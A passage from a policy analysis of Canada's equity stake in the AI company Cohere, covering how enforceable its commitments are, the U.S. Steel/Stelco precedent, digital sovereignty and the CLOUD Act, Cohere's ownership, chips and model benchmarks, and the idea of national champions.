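The two sets of figures are compatible if the larger ones include the smaller, which seems the most natural reading. Cohere would then spend C$1.7 billion of the C$4 billion on computing and C$2.3 billion on research and other construction, and 1,000 of the 1,500 jobs would be technical, with 500 in work such as sales. The government lists only the smaller figures, so the C$4 billion looks like Cohere's own plan, which the company could revise without breaking a promise to Ottawa. The deadline for the 1,500 jobs is also unclear. The 1,000 jobs and C$1.7 billion are therefore the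 better measure of whether Cohere has kept its side of the deal by 2030.

### Whether the promises bind

The government has promised "regular reporting on progress" and says that these reports, combined with staged payments, will hold Cohere accountable. A report can show that Cohere has missed a target, but the government also needs a remedy. McIntyre reported that Leslyn Lewis, the Conservative critic for AI, asked what would happen if Cohere failed to meet its commitments or was bought. The answer depends on which of several mechanisms the agreement contains.

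Because the government is paying in stages, it may attach a condition to the next instalment. For example, the agreement might require Cohere to hire 200 new engineers by the end of 2027 before the government pays again. Such a condition is easy to enforce, because the government can simply withhold the money. But if it has paid in full by 2028, it will have nothing left to withhold in 2030, when the promised jobs and computing are due.

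The threat to withhold money also works poorly if Cohere is thriving, because the company could raise the money from someone else. If Cohere is struggling, it might fail without the federal money, and the shares the government had already bought would lose their value.

A contractual penalty could still apply after the payments end. Cohere might owe C$100,000 for each job it fails to create, or have to buy back the government's shares at their original price. But Canadian courts can refuse to enforce a penalty far out of proportion to the harm, and it is hard to put a dollar value on the harm to the government if Cohere creates 700 jobs rather than 1,000. As a part owner, the government would also bear some of the cost of any penalty, but its 4.5% stake would limit this to about C$4.5 million of every C$100 million.

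A veto would do more to keep the headquarters in Canada. Under Canadian company law, shareholders generally need a two-thirds majority to move a company's incorporation abroad or sell substantially all its assets, so a holder of 4.5% cannot block either step alone. A special share, often called a golden share, can give its owner a veto regardless of the size of its stake. The United States government took one in U.S. Steel when Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company in 2025, and gained the power to stop the headquarters from leaving Pittsburgh. Other investors tend to dislike such vetoes because they can block a profitable sale. No report has described such a veto at Cohere.

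The government has no legal remedy if a company breaks a public pledge. Cohere made such a pledge in September 2023, when it signed Canada's voluntary code of conduct for advanced generative AI. Department of Finance Canada later cited the signing as evidence of Cohere's commitment. A company that breaks the code risks embarrassment, which matters to a firm that sells to governments. The promises about students and the safety institute are probably also legally unenforceable, even if they appear in a signed contract, because a judge would have no way to decide how many student openings were enough.

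The government's language about stages and accountability suggests that later payments are somehow tied to Cohere's progress. If that is the main way to hold Cohere accountable, Ottawa will have real influence for the first few years and much less afterwards.

### U.S. Steel and the promises it made for Stelco

Canada has tried to enforce promises about jobs and production before. In 2007 U.S. Steel bought Stelco, a steelmaker in Hamilton, Ontario. The purchase needed approval under the Investment Canada Act, which lets the government block large foreign takeovers that it does not expect to bring Canada a net benefit. To win approval, U.S. Steel promised the industry minister in writing that over three years it would raise production at the Canadian plants by at least 10% and employ an average of 3,105 people there.

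Then demand for steel collapsed in the financial crisis. By the spring of 2009 U.S. Steel had idled most of its Canadian operations and laid off many workers. The company blamed economic conditions it could not control. The government rejected that defence and in July 2009 took U.S. Steel to the Federal Court, the first time it had sued a foreign investor for breaking such undertakings. It asked for a fine of C$10,000 a day for each of the two broken promises, from November 2008.

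U.S. Steel argued that the penalty provisions were unconstitutional. It lost at trial and on appeal, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. When these preliminary disputes ended in late 2011, no court had decided whether the recession excused the company. The two sides settled that December. U.S. Steel paid no fine but agreed to keep operating in Canada until 2015, invest at least another C$50 million in its plants and give C$3 million to local communities. In 2013 it announced the permanent end of steelmaking in Hamilton, and a year later its Canadian subsidiary sought protection from its creditors.

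The promises in this case had numerical targets, a deadline and the backing of a statute, but the government still could not keep the furnaces running. Part of the reason is that running steel mills without enough orders could easily cost more than the fines, which would have come to about C$23 million (two fines of C$10,000 a day from November 2008 to the settlement). The undertakings did have some value, because the lawsuit won new investment and a few more years of operation.

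Cohere's position is legally different. U.S. Steel made its promises to a minister to get an approval it legally needed. When it broke them, the minister could demand compliance and then ask a court for remedies set out in the Act, including daily fines and a forced sale. Cohere is a Canadian company selling shares, and its promises to the government as an investor would normally be in a shareholder agreement or a related contract. Under such a contract, the government has much the same standing as Nvidia would. It has to rely on whatever rights it negotiated, or prove a loss and sue for damages.

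A contract can be the better tool if the government negotiated well, because it can tie payments to progress, include a veto and run for whatever term both sides agree to. But these terms must be in the contract when both sides sign, because owning shares does not by itself let the government use the Investment Canada Act's penalties later.

### What a Canadian headquarters secures

A company's incorporation, headquarters, research and control can each be in a different country. Incorporation in Canada keeps Cohere under Canadian company law and generally makes it a Canadian resident for tax. A headquarters is where the senior managers work, or at least where the company has its address. Research happens where the engineers and computers are, and whoever has enough votes to choose the directors controls the company.

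Cohere has promised to keep its incorporation and headquarters in Canada. It could keep that promise and still train its largest models in Germany, where its lead investor is building a cloud business. The phrase "Canadian headquarters" also does not rule out a second headquarters in Berlin, which Riehl's September report described.

A foreign company could buy Cohere and still keep its commitment. After U.S. Steel bought Stelco in 2007, the renamed U.S. Steel Canada was still a Canadian corporation with its head office in Hamilton. That would have met Cohere's commitment on paper, but executives in Pittsburgh made the most important decisions.

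The government's best defence against a foreign takeover of Cohere is the Investment Canada Act, which was in place before the government bought any shares. The Act would allow it to review a bid on economic and national security grounds. The Act is much less useful if Cohere gradually moves its work abroad, because a Canadian company needs no permission to hire its next 500 researchers in Berlin or San Francisco.

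Solomon seems to have this sort of loss in mind as well. AI companies such as Taalas and Tenstorrent had already been lost to foreign buyers or the United States when he told Soltys (2026), in *Why Canada invested in Cohere*, that his job was to give companies reasons not to leave. Federal money gives Cohere a reason to stay while some of it has yet to arrive. After that, the jobs and computing commitments would do the most to keep the company's work in Canada, but their targets run only to 2030. The headquarters commitment has no published end date, but Cohere could honour it for decades with most of its researchers outside Canada.

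## Digital sovereignty as the reason for the stake

Carney chose Cohere because it builds AI models, and he does not want Canada to depend on foreign companies for them. The Prime Minister's October release presents the investment as a way for Canadians to build and govern AI "on our own terms".

This aim is usually called digital sovereignty, a country's ability to decide for itself who builds, runs and governs the digital systems it depends on. "Sovereign AI" is a looser phrase, and Nolan (2026), in *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk*, found that it has no settled meaning. Some people use it to mean control over the data a model learns from or processes, some the ability to train a leading model from scratch, and some only keeping sensitive information inside the country. A government or a company can therefore claim progress by choosing the easiest definition.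 Although Gomez sells a competing product, his complaint about "sovereignty washing" by technology firms is fair (AFP, republished by the University of Georgia as *Europe risks ‘total irrelevance’ without sovereign tech*).

### Five kinds of control

Suppose a hospital in Ottawa wants an AI model to summarise patient records. Control over that system has at least five parts:

- **Location:** the country where the records sit.
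- **Law:** the courts and agencies that can demand them.
- **Operation:** who runs the system, and so can read the records, change the software or switch it off.
- **Ownership of the model:** who decides on new versions and the terms of use.
- **Chips:** who supplies the processors.

The table compares three ways for the hospital to get its summaries. One uses an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters so that others can run it on their own machines.

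| | American model in an American company's Canadian data centre | American open-weight model on the hospital's machines | Cohere model on the hospital's machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Canada | Canada | Canada |
| Law | Canadian and American | Canadian | Canadian |
| Operation | American company | Hospital | Hospital |
| Ownership of the model | American company | American company | Cohere |
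| Chips | American designs | American designs | American designs |

Moving the model onto the hospital's own machines changes two rows, law and operation. Replacing the American model with Cohere's then changes only one more. Much of what people want from sovereign AI therefore depends on who runs the model, and less on its developer's nationality.

Losing some kinds of control would also do harm faster than losing others. A foreign operator can stop the service within hours. A model's owner can withhold new versions, but an installed copy keeps working and becomes outdated over months. If a foreign government blocked chip exports, the hospital's existing machines would run for years. In *Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst on sovereign AI* (Romanska, 2026), Frosst compares AI to nuclear power. A Canadian nuclear plant uses imported components but operates under domestic oversight, and Frosst thinks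 AI can work the same way. The comparison is reasonable for parts that Canada can stockpile or replace slowly, but not for a service that someone abroad can end overnight.

### How an American court can reach data in Canada

Data stored in Canada can still be within reach of American law because of the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act, which the United States Congress passed in 2018. Microsoft had refused to give American investigators a customer's emails because it stored them in Ireland. The dispute reached the Supreme Court, and Congress ended it by changing the law. A communications or cloud company under American jurisdiction now has to produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the company stores it.

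In the hospital's case, an American prosecutor investigating a fraud could persuade an American judge to issue a warrant for particular files. The prosecutor would serve it on the cloud company in the United States, and the company would retrieve the files from its Canadian data centre. No Canadian judge would have to approve this. The hospital might not find out, since the court can also order the company not to tell it.

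This power is narrower than some advocates of sovereign AI suggest. Officials need a warrant or another legal order in a criminal investigation, so they cannot browse a hospital's files at will. The company can also ask a judge to cancel the order. However, the Act's own procedure for objecting that an order conflicts with foreign law covers only countries that have a special agreement with the United States. Canada began negotiating one in 2022 and does not seem to have concluded it. Microsoft's legal director in France told a French Senate inquiry in June 2025 that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without French consent, but that this had not happened so far.

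Encryption protects stored files better than it protects files that an AI model is working on. If a hospital encrypts its archive and keeps the key, the cloud company has nothing readable to hand over. But a language model normally has to process a record as plain text to summarise it, and whoever runs the model can usually read that text.

Gomez wrote in a June commentary for Fortune (2026) that storing information in a regional data centre guarantees little unless outside companies also have no remote access to the system. He is right, though he is also describing what Cohere sells. When a customer runs Command on its own machines, the customer is protected because Cohere has no data to produce, not because Cohere is Canadian. Cohere does a large part of its business in the United States and could probably receive an American order to produce data itself.

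### Carney's argument in six steps

On October 29 Carney promised "affordable, secure, sovereign AI, built in Canada for the benefit of Canadians", according to Trinh. He had already made much of the case on June 4 at a Toronto hospital, in a speech that the Prime Minister of Canada (2026) published as *Prime Minister Carney launches Canada’s new national artificial intelligence strategy*. Put together, his statements make roughly this argument:

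1. AI will be essential to Canada's prosperity and security.
2. The strongest systems belong to a few companies in a few countries.
3. Others can use Canada's dependence on those systems against it.
4. A Canadian supplier removes that risk, or at least reduces it.
5. The supplier has to grow to be able to do this.
6. By buying shares, the government helps it grow and gives Canadians part of the gains.

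The first premise, that the economy will depend on AI, is a forecast. Carney said in June that only 12% of Canadian businesses were using AI, so most of the economy doesn't yet depend on it. But he is planning for the next decade, and few people in government or industry would now dispute that forecast.

The second claim is well supported. The United States and China together hold 90% of the world's AI computing power, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI that Nolan cites. But Carney went too far when he said that Canada was one of only four countries with a large language model, because developers in South Korea, Japan and the United Arab Emirates have also trained them. Four may be too many if he meant models that compete with the best, but for tasks such as summarising a contract, Canada has more potential suppliers than he suggested.

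Carney warned in June that AI "could be weaponised against us", as financial payments and supply chains had been. In November, Solomon told Soltys more bluntly that Canada would build its own AI now rather than leave the work to strangers it might have no reason to trust.

The fifth premise is the least clear. In the October release, Carney said that the bigger and faster Cohere grows, the more control businesses and governments have over where they store sensitive data and who sees it. But a bank that runs Cohere's current Command model in its own building already has that control, and a larger model would not add to it. A better model would let the bank do more jobs with a model it controls. For example, it might be able to review a complicated loan, not just summarise it, so the bank would have less reason to send the loan file to an American service.

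That is a good reason to want Cohere to grow, but it partly conflicts with the company's sales pitch. For years Frosst has argued that Cohere's customers don't need the most powerful models. If he is right, Cohere can give Canada much of the promised independence at about its present size. If Carney is right that it needs far more advanced models, Cohere has to compete more directly with companies that have far more money.

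### Eighteen days without Anthropic's newest models

Eight days after Carney's June speech, the United States government showed how quickly foreign customers can lose access to a model. On June 12, the Commerce Department cited national security in ordering Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to suspend access to its most advanced systems, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States". According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), Anthropic then shut off both models for all customers, including Americans, to be sure of complying.

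The directive had not required a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* explains, but it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company probably couldn't check every user's citizenship overnight, so a complete shutdown was the only safe way to obey. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, but the government did not publish it, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Most of what is known about its wording therefore comes from Anthropic. The government lifted the controls on June 30, after eighteen days, according to Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

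Carney, a former central banker, responded that Sunday during a visit to Ireland. He called the problem "model risk" and compared it with the links between banks that spread the 2008 financial crisis, according to The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*. That report described the danger as reliance on a small number of powerful models, while the headline on the Associated Press story by Gillies and Ma (2026) described it as relying too much on American providers. More models from almost anywhere would address the first problem, but the second requires suppliers outside the United States.

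Gomez used the episode to promote a third remedy, which was for customers to install models on their own machines. He told Nolan that the cut-off had "woken everyone up" to the danger of depending on a single entity. Most customers reach a leading model over the internet, so its developer can refuse them at any time, but Cohere can't switch off a model once a customer has installed it.

The cut-off is strong evidence that the dependence is real. Canadian customers lost access to two of the world's most capable models within hours because of a decision Canada had no say in. They received no exemption, even though Canada is a neighbour and an ally.

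The order is weaker evidence that anyone would use AI against Canada. It applied to all foreigners, and no report describes an American demand that Canada could have met to get the models back. It also covered only two models from one company, so customers who had a contract with another supplier, or were willing to use an older Claude model, could have kept working. A deliberate attempt to pressure Canada would probably look different, and might cover every American supplier and come with conditions.

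American customers also lost access in June, even though they had a domestic supplier, which is what Carney wants for Canadians. If Cohere ran its models only in its own data centres, a Canadian government order or a bankruptcy could cut off Canadians too. Only customers with a copy of a model on machines they controlled would have been safe in June, whoever had made the model.

Cohere's models would probably have filled the gap for summarising documents and searching files. But a company that had chosen Fable 5 because nothing else could do the work would have had to wait.

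### Whether sovereignty requires shares

If Carney's first five premises are true, Canada should want Cohere, or a company like it, to exist and grow, but it doesn't follow that the government should own about 4.5% of Cohere. A small stake gives the government no more right to run Cohere's models than any customer has. The federal C$1.6 billion is also at most 23% of the C$7 billion round, so it makes Cohere bigger only if private investors would not have supplied the same amount.

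The promise that Canadians will share in the gains is a good reason to prefer shares to a grant once the government has decided to give Cohere money. But it does not justify the stake on grounds of sovereignty, because a government could share in the gains of any successful company, including an American one, without becoming more sovereign. That justification requires comparing shares with the other ways to gain sovereignty, of which there are at least four.

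The government could instead spend the money on Cohere's software. Over four years, C$1.6 billion would come to C$400 million a year, or roughly 70% of Cohere's estimated recurring revenue in September. The company would grow, and ministries would have models running on their own machines and find out whether the software was any good. Lightbound, the procurement minister, spoke in 2025 of making the government "a strong market for Canadian AI solutions", according to the Government of Canada. Under the June strategy, departments are to buy from Canadian firms first.

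Cohere has to pay for chips and researchers before it has a new model to sell, but a careful government department would not pay until the software works. Few departments could make good use of C$400 million of AI software a year, and rushing them would waste money. A long contract could help Cohere raise private capital against the promised income, but it would commit the government to products that do not exist yet.

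By Gomez's own ranking, the money might do more good in a public data centre. He told Nolan that domestically controlled infrastructure was "the first piece of the puzzle", and Cohere runs no data centres of its own, according to the AFP story. At roughly US$40 million per megawatt, C$1.6 billion would pay for just under 30 megawatts. Universities and Cohere's Canadian competitors could use the data centre too, and it would stay in public hands if Cohere moved or failed. The government already plans some of this. In June Carney promised a public AI supercomputer and another C$700 million to help smaller companies get computing power.

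A data centre without a model gives Canada only a place to run other people's software. Its chips also lose most of their value within several years, whereas Cohere's shares might gain value. The investment would also buy some computing in Canada if Cohere keeps its promise to commit C$1.7 billion to it.

The cheapest route to digital sovereignty is to run open-weight models on Canadian machines, and Cohere has made this easier. It released Command A+, its most powerful language model at the time, for anyone to download, according to BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*. "This tech needs to be controlled by the people who use it," Frosst wrote in July, when Cohere signed an open letter in favour of such releases, which Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Google also signed. A department with its own servers can already run Command A+ without owning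 any Cohere shares, and its copy would keep working if Cohere went bankrupt or was bought by an American company.

A government that relied on freely released models would need developers to keep making them, and would have no say if a developer published one version and kept the next to itself. Running a popular Chinese model, such as DeepSeek or Kimi, on a machine with no outside connection stops it from sending data abroad, but doesn't remove any bias or hidden behaviour that its developer trained into it. A Canadian developer would be easier to question, and Canadian law could compel it to answer.

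Gomez says one of the first lessons of computer science is not to build a system with a single point of failure. Canada could follow this advice by signing contracts with several foreign suppliers, but this would help much less if one government could stop them all. Suppose Canada has two suppliers, and each has a 5% chance of cutting it off in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing both in the same year is 0.25%. If both are American and a single order from Washington would stop both, the chance is still close to 5%.

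Contracts with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would therefore have protected a customer from the June order, but not from a broader one. To guard against a broader order, Canada needs suppliers under different governments. *Cohere and Mistral see the upside* (Hemmadi, 2025) described Cohere and the French company Mistral as surprise beneficiaries of American attempts to dominate AI, because customers were looking for such alternatives. Canada could sign with Mistral now. France might put its own needs first in a crisis, but France and the United States are unlikely to cut Canada off at the same time.

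Carney has not ruled out relying on allies. When reporters asked in June whether Canada's technology alliance with Germany was meant as an alternative to the big American companies, he said the short answer was "yes", according to CFJC Today. Gomez also accepts that most countries can't build every part of an AI system. He wants democracies to "back champions and not spread our bets", with each country relying on others for what it lacks. This is compatible with his warning about single points of failure if there are several champions in different countries. But governments would have to pick those champions, and economists are generally skeptical of governments picking winners.

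The best argument for shares is that the four alternatives all depend on companies outside the United States and China continuing to build good models. Canada can't usefully buy from Cohere, download its models or use it as a second supplier if those models have fallen too far behind. Training costs a great deal before there is a product to sell, and few companies outside the two countries are attempting it. An investor can provide that much money at that stage, which a customer rarely will. If private investors would have left a substantial part of the round unfilled, the federal money could help one of these companies keep competing.

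Keeping Cohere competitive, however, does not guarantee that Canada can use what it builds. None of the five published commitments gives the government a right to run Cohere's models, and none obliges the company to keep publishing them. The government could protect sovereignty more directly by obtaining a permanent licence to run each new model on Canadian machines, with an independent party holding a copy of the model's parameters in case Cohere fails or a foreign company buys it. Software customers often make similar arrangements for source code. Cohere would lose little by agreeing, since it already gives some of its models away. The unpublished agreement may contain such a licence. If it doesn't, the government could invest C$1.6 billion in Cohere and still depend on a new foreign owner for access to the next version of Command.

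## How much independence Cohere can give Canada

Cohere can make Canada less dependent on foreign companies only as far as it can do without them. It trains its models on American chips in data centres that other companies run, and a German company may soon be one of its largest shareholders. Its best general model scores far below the leading American models, so customers who choose Cohere for more control give up some quality.

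### Who owns Cohere

Cohere is private, so it does not have to publish its owners' stakes, and no full list seems to be public. Trinh cited the data firm CB Insights' count of more than 60 investors. A few stakes can be estimated from published amounts, assuming the Series E fills and Aleph Alpha's owners get 10% of the combined company before the new money arrives.

| Holder | Estimated share | Basis |
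|---|---|---|
| Government of Canada | 4.5% | C$1.6 billion in the Series E |
| Business Development Bank of Canada and Nexxus | About 1% | US$100 million in 2025, diluted since |
| Schwarz Group, new money only | At most 2.4% | US$600 million, if all of it buys shares |
| Aleph Alpha's owners, including Schwarz | About 8% | 10% of the company, diluted by the Series E |
| Everyone else | About 84% | The remainder |

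"Everyone else" means the founders, the employees and dozens of other investors. Sacra lists earlier backers from Canada, including Radical Ventures, Inovia and an Ontario hospital workers' pension plan, and from the United States, including Tiger Global, Salesforce and the chip designers AMD and Nvidia. Canadians may own most of Cohere, but nobody has published figures that show it.

Even less is public about the board, which hires the chief executive and has to approve any merger. Sacra names one investor who took a seat in 2021, Mike Volpi of Index Ventures. Neither the Canadian government nor Schwarz seems to have announced a seat. A federal nominee would be of limited use anyway, because Canadian law requires directors to act in the interests of the company, whoever chose them. Canadian incorporation doesn't guarantee a Canadian board either, since federal law requires only a quarter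 of a company's directors to be resident Canadians and Ontario law requires none.

Schwarz could end up with a larger stake in Cohere than the Canadian government. Schwarz already owns part of Aleph Alpha, so on these estimates its total stake could range from about 2% to just over 10%.

Some of the management and research would also be German. Ilhan Scheer, Aleph Alpha's co-chief executive, will become Cohere's chief operating officer when the deal closes, and Aleph Alpha's Heidelberg office will be a research centre, according to Cohere. In Newcomer Pod's *Aidan Gomez Unfiltered on AGI, China & AI's Biggest Risk* (2026), Gomez said that Cohere's home would then be both Canada and Germany, and that he lived in Britain.

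The German connection mostly helps if the danger is a decision made in Washington. Germany would have its own reasons to oppose a sale to an American buyer, and it too can review foreign takeovers. The connection could hurt Canada when the two countries want different things. If computing capacity ran short, Cohere might have to decide whether to serve a Canadian or a German ministry first, and a 4.5% stake would not guarantee Canada priority. When the companies signed their agreement in September, Cohere (2026) advertised "unique governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty". If these include, for example, a German veto over moving research out of Heidelberg, they would protect Germany partly by limiting what Canada could ask for.

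### Chips from a shareholder

Cohere told American senators in a written submission, *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), that it was independent, unlike its rivals, because it had not taken billions of dollars from a technology giant. That may still be true, since nobody has said how much Nvidia has invested in Cohere. But Cohere also needs Nvidia's products. Newsio (2025) reports that Cohere trained its early models on reserved Google chips, then moved towards Nvidia's H100 processors during 2024.

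Nvidia benefits twice from this arrangement, because some of the money it invests can come back as chip sales. It probably can't use its shares to stop Cohere from buying other companies' chips, since its rival AMD is a shareholder too. Gomez has also said that Cohere must support a range of hardware because its customers want to run its models on different platforms (Riehl, 2026, *Aidan Gomez says Cohere won’t get into the business of making chips*).

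Buying from both Nvidia and AMD protects Cohere from a shortage or price rise at one of them, but both companies must obey the US government. Factories in Taiwan make most of their chips, but American export rules still cover them because the rules also apply to goods made abroad with American technology. Canada has long been able to buy AI chips without an individual licence, but the US government can change that. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced caps on sales to most countries but exempted Canada and Germany as close allies. The Trump administration scrapped that plan four months later.

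Riehl reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral explored or began developing their own chips this year, and that Google, which has designed its own for about a decade, was working on a new one. A company that designs a chip around its own models can run them more cheaply and buy less from Nvidia. Gomez said in September that Cohere would not develop its own, "because there's so much more we could do". Canada loses little independence as a result, because a Cohere chip would almost certainly need American design software and a factory with American equipment, so it would fall under the same export rules.

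### Other companies' data centres

Cohere rents its computing power. Its partner in the Canadian data-centre project that received C$240 million of federal money is CoreWeave, an American cloud company in which Nvidia has also invested. The machines are in Canada, but CoreWeave has to obey American court orders and export rules. An order to stop serving Cohere could prevent it from training the next version of Command, though it would not affect the copies that customers already run.

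Cohere also sells its models through the big American cloud providers, where the same law applies. A customer that wants a Canadian operator but doesn't want to run its own servers can go to Bell, which offers Cohere's models from its data centres in Canada.

In Germany, Schwarz will supply Cohere with computing through its STACKIT cloud and is building a data centre for 100,000 AI chips, according to CFi.CN's *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026). The C$1.7 billion that Cohere has promised to spend in Canada would buy about 30 megawatts, enough for about 15,000 chips at roughly two kilowatts each, including cooling and networking. Even a fifth of Schwarz's site would give Cohere more computing than that. A European owner would make Cohere less exposed to American orders but would also give it a good reason to train its largest models in Germany.

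### Command A+ and its rivals

Command A+, which Cohere released on May 20, 2026, is the company's first mixture-of-experts model. An ordinary language model uses all its parameters to predict each word. A mixture-of-experts model replaces part of each layer with many smaller networks, called experts. A router scores the experts for each word, sends the word to the few with the highest scores and combines their results. The router and experts learn during training which words each expert handles, and the split rarely follows subjects such as law or medicine.

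Command A+ has 218 billion parameters but uses only 25 billion of them for each word, according to Cohere's documentation. The older Command A used all of its 111 billion. The new model therefore needs less than a quarter as much arithmetic per word, although it has about twice as many parameters to store what it has learned.

The design saves no memory, because the router may use any expert for the next word. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, the model would take up 436 gigabytes, and two H100 chips hold only 160. At 4 bits per parameter, it takes up about 109 gigabytes and fits. This compression can reduce accuracy somewhat, but it allows Command A+ to run on two H100s or on one of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, according to The Decoder.

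The model is much better than its predecessor, Command A Reasoning. Scores rose from 37% to 85% on τ²-Bench Telecom, which tests whether an AI agent can solve a phone customer's technical problems, and from 3% to 25% on Terminal-Bench Hard, a set of difficult tasks an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer.

Command A+ compares less well with other companies' models. It scored just under 37 in May on the Intelligence Index, which the independent tester Artificial Analysis compiles from the results of many tests. That was about level with Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from the previous October, and with Google's Gemma 4 31B. Google, like Cohere, gives its model away, and Gemma has a seventh as many parameters as Command A+.

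By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with a score of 65, according to Artificial Analysis (2026) in *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Its 28-point lead over Command A+ is only a rough guide, because Artificial Analysis revised the index in October. New versions usually contain harder tests, so Command A+ would probably score lower today and the real gap is likely wider.

Cohere does not lead among open-weight models either. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reported that the strongest of these in early December, on another Artificial Analysis index, was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. BetaKit's *Cohere releases its most powerful AI model as open source* reported that 41% of the AI models downloaded last year came from China, and Cohere presents Command A+ as a secure alternative to these. For a ministry that will not run a Chinese model,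 the relevant rivals are Mistral's models and the American open ones, and Command A+ was roughly level with some of those in May.

Cohere's later releases have been smaller or more specialised. *North Mini Code* introduced an open coding model with 30 billion parameters and modest hardware needs. Cohere says its speech-to-text model, Transcribe 2, makes fewer errors in English than any other open-weight model. A company of Cohere's size can more realistically lead a field with a specialised model like this. Cohere called Command A+ the last of the Command A family, so a successor is presumably on the way, but none seems to have appeared by early December.

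### "Frontier fatalism" and the cost of catching up

On the day of Carney's announcement, Cohere's three founders published an essay called "Who gets to build the frontier for AI". It criticized "frontier fatalism", apparently the belief that only a few very rich laboratories can still build the most advanced models. Telecompaper reported that the new money would support Cohere's ambition to build its own frontier models.

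Four months earlier, Gomez had sounded rather fatalistic himself when he told Newcomer Pod, "We're not trying to compete at the very frontier," and called a contest over who could spend the most money "a losing race". The two positions are compatible if the founders mean the frontier for a particular kind of customer, such as the best model a bank can run on a few chips. Or Gomez may have become more ambitious once C$7 billion was within reach.

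Cohere's entire round of C$7 billion (US$5 billion) is very little for building a general model to rival Anthropic's or OpenAI's. Anthropic had revenue of US$17 billion and an operating loss of US$567 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), so its operating costs were about US$17.6 billion. Cohere's round would have covered those costs for 26 days. If Cohere spread the money over three years, Anthropic would spend about 40 times as much each year, even if its costs stopped growing.

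Much of Anthropic's spending goes on running models for its customers. But even if only a quarter went on research and training, US$5 billion would cover that work for just 15 weeks. Anthropic has also committed to about US$895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Cohere could not match that even with ten funding rounds.

A better argument against fatalism is that followers can progress more cheaply than leaders. They can copy published methods, skip experiments that failed elsewhere and buy chips that do more for the same price. Chinese developers have produced strong models despite American limits on the chips they can buy. Cohere can also leave out things its customers don't need, such as video. Its C$7 billion target for the round, which the news agency dpa put at €4.7 billion, is also well above the €3 billion that its nearest peer, Mistral, raised in September.

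Cohere should be able to use that money to build a much better model than Command A+. Whether it narrows the gap depends on how much the leaders improve in the meantime, and they have far more to spend. I expect Cohere to stay behind on general ability and perhaps lead in a few business tasks.

### When a weaker model is good enough

Cohere replies that its customers rarely need the best model. Gomez told Newcomer Pod that models had become good enough for 90% of what businesses want to do, and that companies were still catching up with what models could do one or two years earlier. On this view, the bottleneck is connecting a model to a company's files, rules and staff. A bank that cannot legally send its loan files to an American service also gains nothing from that service's higher score.

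This is convincing for single tasks that a person checks, such as summarising a contract. It is weaker for agents, which Cohere also sells, because their errors accumulate. Suppose an agent needs 20 steps to process a claim, and one mistake spoils the result. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes 82% of claims correctly. At 95% per step, it completes only 36% correctly, so a small difference in quality can decide whether the product is worth buying.

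Security is another exception. An attacker can use the strongest model available, so a defender with a much weaker one is at a disadvantage. According to Goldman, the policy researcher Anton Leicht has argued that middle powers need access to the best foreign defensive systems to protect themselves from AI-powered threats. Cohere's planned purchase of AISLE may help, but Canada will probably still want American models for some defensive work.

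Adequate quality also makes Cohere easier to replace, since several other companies offer models of that quality for free. Gomez answers that open models cost more than they appear to, because a customer who runs one has to build the surrounding software and keep updating it. He compared this to databases, which few companies choose to maintain alone. He has a point, and it applies to Cohere's own free models too. A ministry that pays Cohere to do this work gets a more useful system, but it also comes to depend on Cohere's engineers.

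### A federal department with its own copy

Gomez wrote in his June commentary for Fortune that governments could take "full custody" of Cohere's models. Suppose a federal department does this with Command A+, running it on its own servers to summarise benefit applications and draft replies in English and French. It also pays for North, Cohere's agent platform, to connect the model to its files.

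**If an American company bought Cohere,** the model would keep working and the applications would stay on the department's servers. The new owner couldn't take Command A+ back, because Cohere released it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and alter it permanently. VentureBeat reported that this was a first for the company, and the new owner could keep the next Command model closed. North is more vulnerable because the department can use it only for as long as its contract allows. The new owner could raise the price, stop fixing security flaws or decline to renew. If the owner's engineers had remote access for maintenance, the department would have to cut it off to keep the files out of reach of American courts.

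**The United States blocks chip exports to Canada.** The department's chips and everything on them keep running, but the department cannot easily add more chips or replace those that break. If it had 100 chips and lost 5% of those left each year, it would still have about 81 after four years, so a modest stock of spares would carry it through a long dispute. Cohere would suffer sooner, because training a new model takes thousands of chips. It might be able to train in Germany if the block did not extend there.

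**Cohere's models fall two years behind.** The model still writes summaries as well as it did on the first day, and the department can give it new benefit rules by adding them to the documents it searches. But the department misses out on improvements. A newer model might check an entire application for errors, and staff who know this may start pasting files into an American chatbot, which would defeat the purpose of the private system. The department can instead load another company's open-weight model onto the same servers. It would have to test the replacement and perhaps rebuild its connection to North, which might take months, but it would not need Cohere's permission or new chips.

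## National champions and the objection to picking winners

The ministers behind the Cohere investment want more than a useful AI model for federal departments, which a small developer could supply. On November 2, 2026, four days after Carney's announcement, Finance Minister François-Philippe Champagne told the Canadian Club of Ottawa that Cohere was "a poster child of what you want to do" (Riehl, 2026, *Finance Minister calls Cohere the "poster child" for government investment*). He said that other countries had supported their own AI champions and made clear that Canada was open to repeating the deal with other companies.

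### What makes a company a champion

A national champion is a domestic firm that the government aims to help grow until it can compete worldwide. That purpose is the main difference between a national champion and other companies that deal with the state.

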